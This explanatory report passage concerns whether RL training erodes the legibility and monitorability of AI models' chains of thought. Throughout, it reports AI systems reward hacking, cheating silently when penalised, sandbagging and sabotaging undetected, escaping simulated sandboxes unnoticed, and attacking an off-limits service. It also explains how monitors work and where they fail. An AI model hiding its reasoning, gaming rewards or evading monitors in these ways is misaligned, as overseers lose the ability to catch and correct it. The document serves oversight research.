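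Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea with a small network that was shown a handwritten digit and had to name any even digit if it was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. RL kept the network closer to its starting point than imitating arbitrary labels did. But when the researchers chose labels as close as possible to the network's existing answers, imitation caused even less forgetting than RL. Imitating the outputs of an RL-trained network gave about the same result as RL itself. The amount of forgetting depended on which right answers the network learned to give, not on the training method.

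The formula also shows why novel tasks may be different. The nearest perfect policy is 0.69 nats away if the starting model succeeds half the time, but 6.9 nats away if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. In the second case, training has few successes to learn from, so any odd wording in them can spread. RL's tendency to stay close to the starting model is therefore compatible with Sullivan and Koller's experiment, in which the model that already solved most problems showed no extra drift.

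The two studies also use different baselines. Shenfeld and colleagues measure a model's distance from its own starting point, while Sullivan and Koller measure its distance from human language. Training on human-written solutions can move a model far from its starting point while bringing its text closer to what people write. Neither distance measures legibility directly.

### Whether a cap on drift caps performance

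This last point matters most for Sullivan and Koller's third theorem, in which any fixed cap on drift also lowers the maximum reward. They conclude that developers may be unable to keep chains of thought monitorable without harming performance on the hardest tasks. That would follow if capping drift were the same as capping illegibility.

A simple case shows that it isn't. Suppose people use two plain English sentences equally often, and a model uses the first with probability 0.999 and the second with probability 0.001. Its drift is

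0.5 ln(0.5/0.999) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.001) ≈ 2.76 nats

Anyone can still read everything the model writes. If the probability of the first sentence rises to 0.999999, the drift rises to 6.21 nats, but the text is just as readable.

The opposite case is more worrying. A model could write exactly as people do half the time and produce gibberish the other half. Every human text would then be half as likely as it should be, so the model's drift would be at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. That is only a quarter of the drift of the model that repeats a plain sentence, so a cap of 1 nat would rule out that model but allow the one that writes gibberish half the time.

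The same arithmetic explains how the theorem works. Suppose people answer a question correctly half the time and a model answers it correctly 99.9% of the time. The model's drift is 2.76 nats even if its right and wrong solutions read exactly like human ones, because it has almost stopped making human mistakes. Capping drift at 0.51 nats would limit its accuracy to 90%. The theorem is correct, but the lost reward can come entirely from forcing the model to keep making mistakes.

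Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They argue that most human solutions to a frontier problem are wrong, so a model that kept the usual human reasoning but gave right answers would be attaching new meanings to the old words. This is a fair argument against a model that changes only its answers. But a model can also write correct solutions that people rarely find but can still follow. For example, many more mathematicians can check some proofs than could discover them. Such a model's solutions would differ greatly from what people usually write but remain easy to read.

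Sullivan and Koller also see DeepSeek's language reward as consistent with the theorem, since it slightly lowered coding performance. But that reward limits which language a model uses, not its KL divergence, and it left maths performance about the same. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't determine how much reward a model would lose under a given cap in practice. To measure how legibility itself affects accuracy, researchers could train models on novel tasks with a reward for an independent reader's success, and compare them with models trained on answers alone.

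## Overseeing frontier models through their reasoning

Developers now rely on models' reasoning text for oversight, so drift in that text can weaken oversight. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor, itself a language model, that checks GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, including during training. If RL on checkable answers made reasoning unreadable, such monitors should miss more misbehaviour. The newest models' reasoning did become less useful to monitors in 2026, but unreadable text was only a small part of the cause.

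### Why developers read the reasoning

Tomek Korbak and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that readable reasoning gives overseers a useful but fragile way to monitor models. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many dependent steps it can complete before it has to write something down. The written token then enters at the first layer, and the calculation continues. If a network could manage 50 dependent steps per token and a plan needed 500, the model would have to write down intermediate results at least nine times. Korbak and colleagues expect the most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, to require long planning of this kind, which a monitor could then read.

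The architecture forces the model to write something but not to write English, a habit that comes from human data. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) called this lucky and listed four ways to lose it. The language could drift, developers could train on the reasoning text directly, training on answers could change the reasoning indirectly, or new architectures could reason without text. Korbak added that monitoring also works because models struggle to leave information out of their reasoning even when told to.

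Other researchers doubt that a model's written reasoning reflects its computation. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes work from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory, where replacing a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text didn't reduce its performance on a formal task. In another experiment, rows of dots worked in place of readable reasoning. A third study found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by open models had little effect on their answers to maths questions. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that RL encourages models to write faithfully.

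These results are a serious problem for anyone who treats each sentence as a record of the model's thinking, but they are less damaging to the argument about hard tasks. Dots may let a network do extra calculation, but because they are all identical, they can't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer. A monitor can also succeed even if most of the text is padding, as long as one sentence reveals the plan.

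Early tests supported this. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues looked for reward hacking in the programming work of OpenAI's o3-mini. Reward hacking is when a model earns its reward through a flaw in the task. Reading the model's reasoning was far more effective than checking its actions and outputs alone, even though one of the monitors, GPT-4o, was weaker than o3-mini.

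### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations. In some, the researchers add a hint to a question and the monitor has to work out whether the hint changed the model's answer. Others use maths problems that can be solved only with certain theorems, and ask which ones the model used. A third group checks whether the monitor can predict a measurable fact about the result, such as whether a program cheated on its tests. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind this work, scores monitors by

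monitorability = (true positive rate) × (true negative rate)

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears none of the honest work, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Most of the models were fairly easy to monitor, and longer reasoning made them easier. In almost every setting, monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and outputs. One exception was a test of whether models were flattering the user, where scores were very low.

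OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its largest RL training runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. This is direct evidence against the idea that more training on answers steadily makes reasoning useless to an overseer. But it comes from only two runs, and OpenAI warned that much larger ones could still reduce monitorability.

Model size also affected how easy models were to monitor. A larger network can compute more in its activations before it writes a token. OpenAI found that a smaller model, given more time to reason, could often nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and slight loss of ability a "monitorability tax". It trained each size of model only once, so the exact tax is uncertain.

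Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether a hint had affected its answer, also improved monitoring. The improvement was larger when the monitor could read the model's reasoning about the follow-up than when it could read only the reply. The reasoning revealed more than the replies did.

### Control over the text

A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to disguise it. To test this, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gave 13 models standard problems along with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to use only lowercase letters. The models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and often noted that they were failing without correcting it. Control fell with longer reasoning and with more RL, dropping by more than a factor of ten during the RL training of one open model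 with 7 billion parameters.

This reassuring result lasted only months before OpenAI reported a sharp rise in control in September 2026. The table compares chains of thought of similar length, from 750 to 1,250 tokens.

| Model | Instructions about reasoning obeyed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra's control increased during RL, the opposite of the earlier pattern, so more RL doesn't always affect control in the same way. OpenAI doesn't know why. It is fairly confident that training put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning text, and it doesn't think changes in architecture explain the difference. Astra's ability to solve problems without written reasoning increased along with its control.

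Astra's reasoning was also less useful to monitors than Sol's at most lengths, mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, and often left out the evidence a monitor needed. In several tests the gap largely closed when both models wrote at length. It didn't close in a test with health questions, where a hint changed Astra's answers but Astra justified them on other grounds, which made its reasoning legible but unfaithful.

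Only a small part of the decline resembles language drift. In one programming test, OpenAI found Astra's wording somewhat more ambiguous and less legible than Sol's. It found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a task in unrelated text.

The results were more worrying when researchers told Astra to avoid detection. It could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it completed some sabotage tasks unnoticed. But in one sabotage test, a monitor tuned to catch as much as possible missed almost nothing when it had access to both Astra's actions and its reasoning.

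OpenAI released Astra partly because it judged the model better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But OpenAI made these judgements by reading chains of thought, so a model that wrote less about its misbehaviour could also have received fewer flags. A test based on actions avoids this problem. When researchers placed an off-limits service beside some very hard cybersecurity tasks, Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of attempts and Astra never did. Even this result is weaker evidence of good behaviour if a model behaves well because it recognises a test.

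### Reasoning that never reaches the page

In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, working with the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), published *Loss of Oversight*, which draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might erode. AISI then tested new models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

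The largest change is in what models can do without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for earlier models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates 15 to 40 minutes on a wider set of tasks. Its researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade.

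This doesn't refute Korbak and colleagues' argument, because a long enough task should still require the model to reason in text. But tasks must be longer before text becomes necessary, so a model can do more misbehaviour without needing to write anything a monitor could read.

AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Newer models were better at this than older ones, but they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that the report gives no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

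In another experiment, a monitor saw only the actions, not the reasoning, of models trying to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-launch version with safeguards switched off. The model refused in 64% of all episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 0.36 × 45% = 16% of them. Monitors caught almost every escape that needed the most complex actions. The result is evidence that monitoring actions alone is becoming less effective, but not that reasoning has become illegible.

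Another problem is that models may suspect they are being tested and behave differently when they think nobody is checking, which makes tests a weaker guide to ordinary use. In one test before its release, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Researchers could see this awareness because the reasoning was readable. Awareness can also leave them less to read, as OpenAI found when its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew about a monitor.

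凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning. But the institute sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

### Why penalising bad reasoning backfires

If a model is penalised in training for planning to cheat in its chain of thought, it can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not mentioning it. Suppose cheating earns a reward of 1 on a task the model can't otherwise solve, and a monitor subtracts 0.5 when the model admits to cheating in its reasoning. Giving up earns 0, cheating openly earns 0.5, and cheating silently earns 1. The penalty makes the reasoning look better, but it favours silent cheating, which is the behaviour overseers most need to catch.

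Baker and colleagues found this effect when they made a monitor's judgement part of the reward. Moderate training made the agents behave better, but after too much, they still cheated at a significant rate and their reasoning no longer revealed their intent.

OpenAI has committed not to put direct training pressure on the reasoning of its frontier models. The methods that made DeepSeek's R1 readable could also teach a model to hide misbehaviour. A reward for keeping to one language seems less likely to do so, because it doesn't depend on whether the reasoning reveals misbehaviour. The reward model that scored R1's reasoning for harmlessness is a more obvious risk, because a model can score well by leaving harmful intentions out of the text. DeepSeek's scores for accuracy and following instructions don't measure whether R1 learned to do this.

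### Training for a reader

Training a model to help readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones may be safer than training it to produce nice-looking text. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this on school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They first found that training a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder to check. People working under a time limit made nearly twice as many mistakes judging the heavily optimised solutions as judging less optimised ones.

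Their remedy is a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In its helpful role, the prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in its sneaky role, for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The researchers then retrain the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeat. Without the sneaky role, the helpful prover could learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes, as policies learn to exploit a fixed reward model.

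Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People, who had played no part in the training, also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. However, they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the training also produced a model that was better at deceiving them.

Training the helpful prover to be legible limited its accuracy gain to only about half that of a model trained for correct answers alone. Sullivan and Koller's theorem couldn't provide this kind of comparison, though the result covers one narrow task with one training method. The game also needs problems with known answers, so that the researchers can tell a helpful solution from a sneaky one.

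The method might not solve the monitoring problem either. A solution can be easy to check even if the model reached the answer another way, and checking the mathematics doesn't show the model's motives. The method is therefore better suited to the explanation a model gives its user than to a private chain of thought.

A study by Roytburg and colleagues suggests that the need for such training is growing. They measured transfer utility, which is whether weaker models can finish a task when given part of a stronger model's reasoning. Across 84,000 chains of thought from 12 reasoning models, the best-performing and the most efficient models ranked lowest on this measure. A strong model may simply skip steps that it finds easy, but a weaker monitor still lacks those steps.

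Transfer utility also helped predict whether weak monitors could verify reasoning in maths and logic, where each step builds on earlier ones. It predicted this less well for reasoning that depended mainly on facts. Roytburg and colleagues found that open reward models' scores for correctness didn't track transfer utility, so training on those scores probably wouldn't encourage text that weaker readers can use. They measured this kind of legibility but didn't train models to improve it.

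### Reading activations instead

Activation monitoring would look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's internal activity. Activations exist even when the model writes no chain of thought, so they are the natural place to look for the reasoning behind Astra's unexplained answers.

Such tools have not yet made up for the loss in a frontier model. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is still investigating. After Astra's release, Korbak wrote that reading chains of thought "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack. The limits of probes, described earlier, help explain why. For example, a probe trained on cheating that a model openly discusses might miss cheating it doesn't mention.

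OpenAI suggested in 2025 that its evaluations could help compare interpretability tools with chain-of-thought monitoring. Running them on Astra would directly test whether a monitor with access to activations can catch the cases that a text monitor now misses. The result would matter for future releases. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned against a race into unmonitorability. OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour extends to new situations, but it hasn't said where that limit is.
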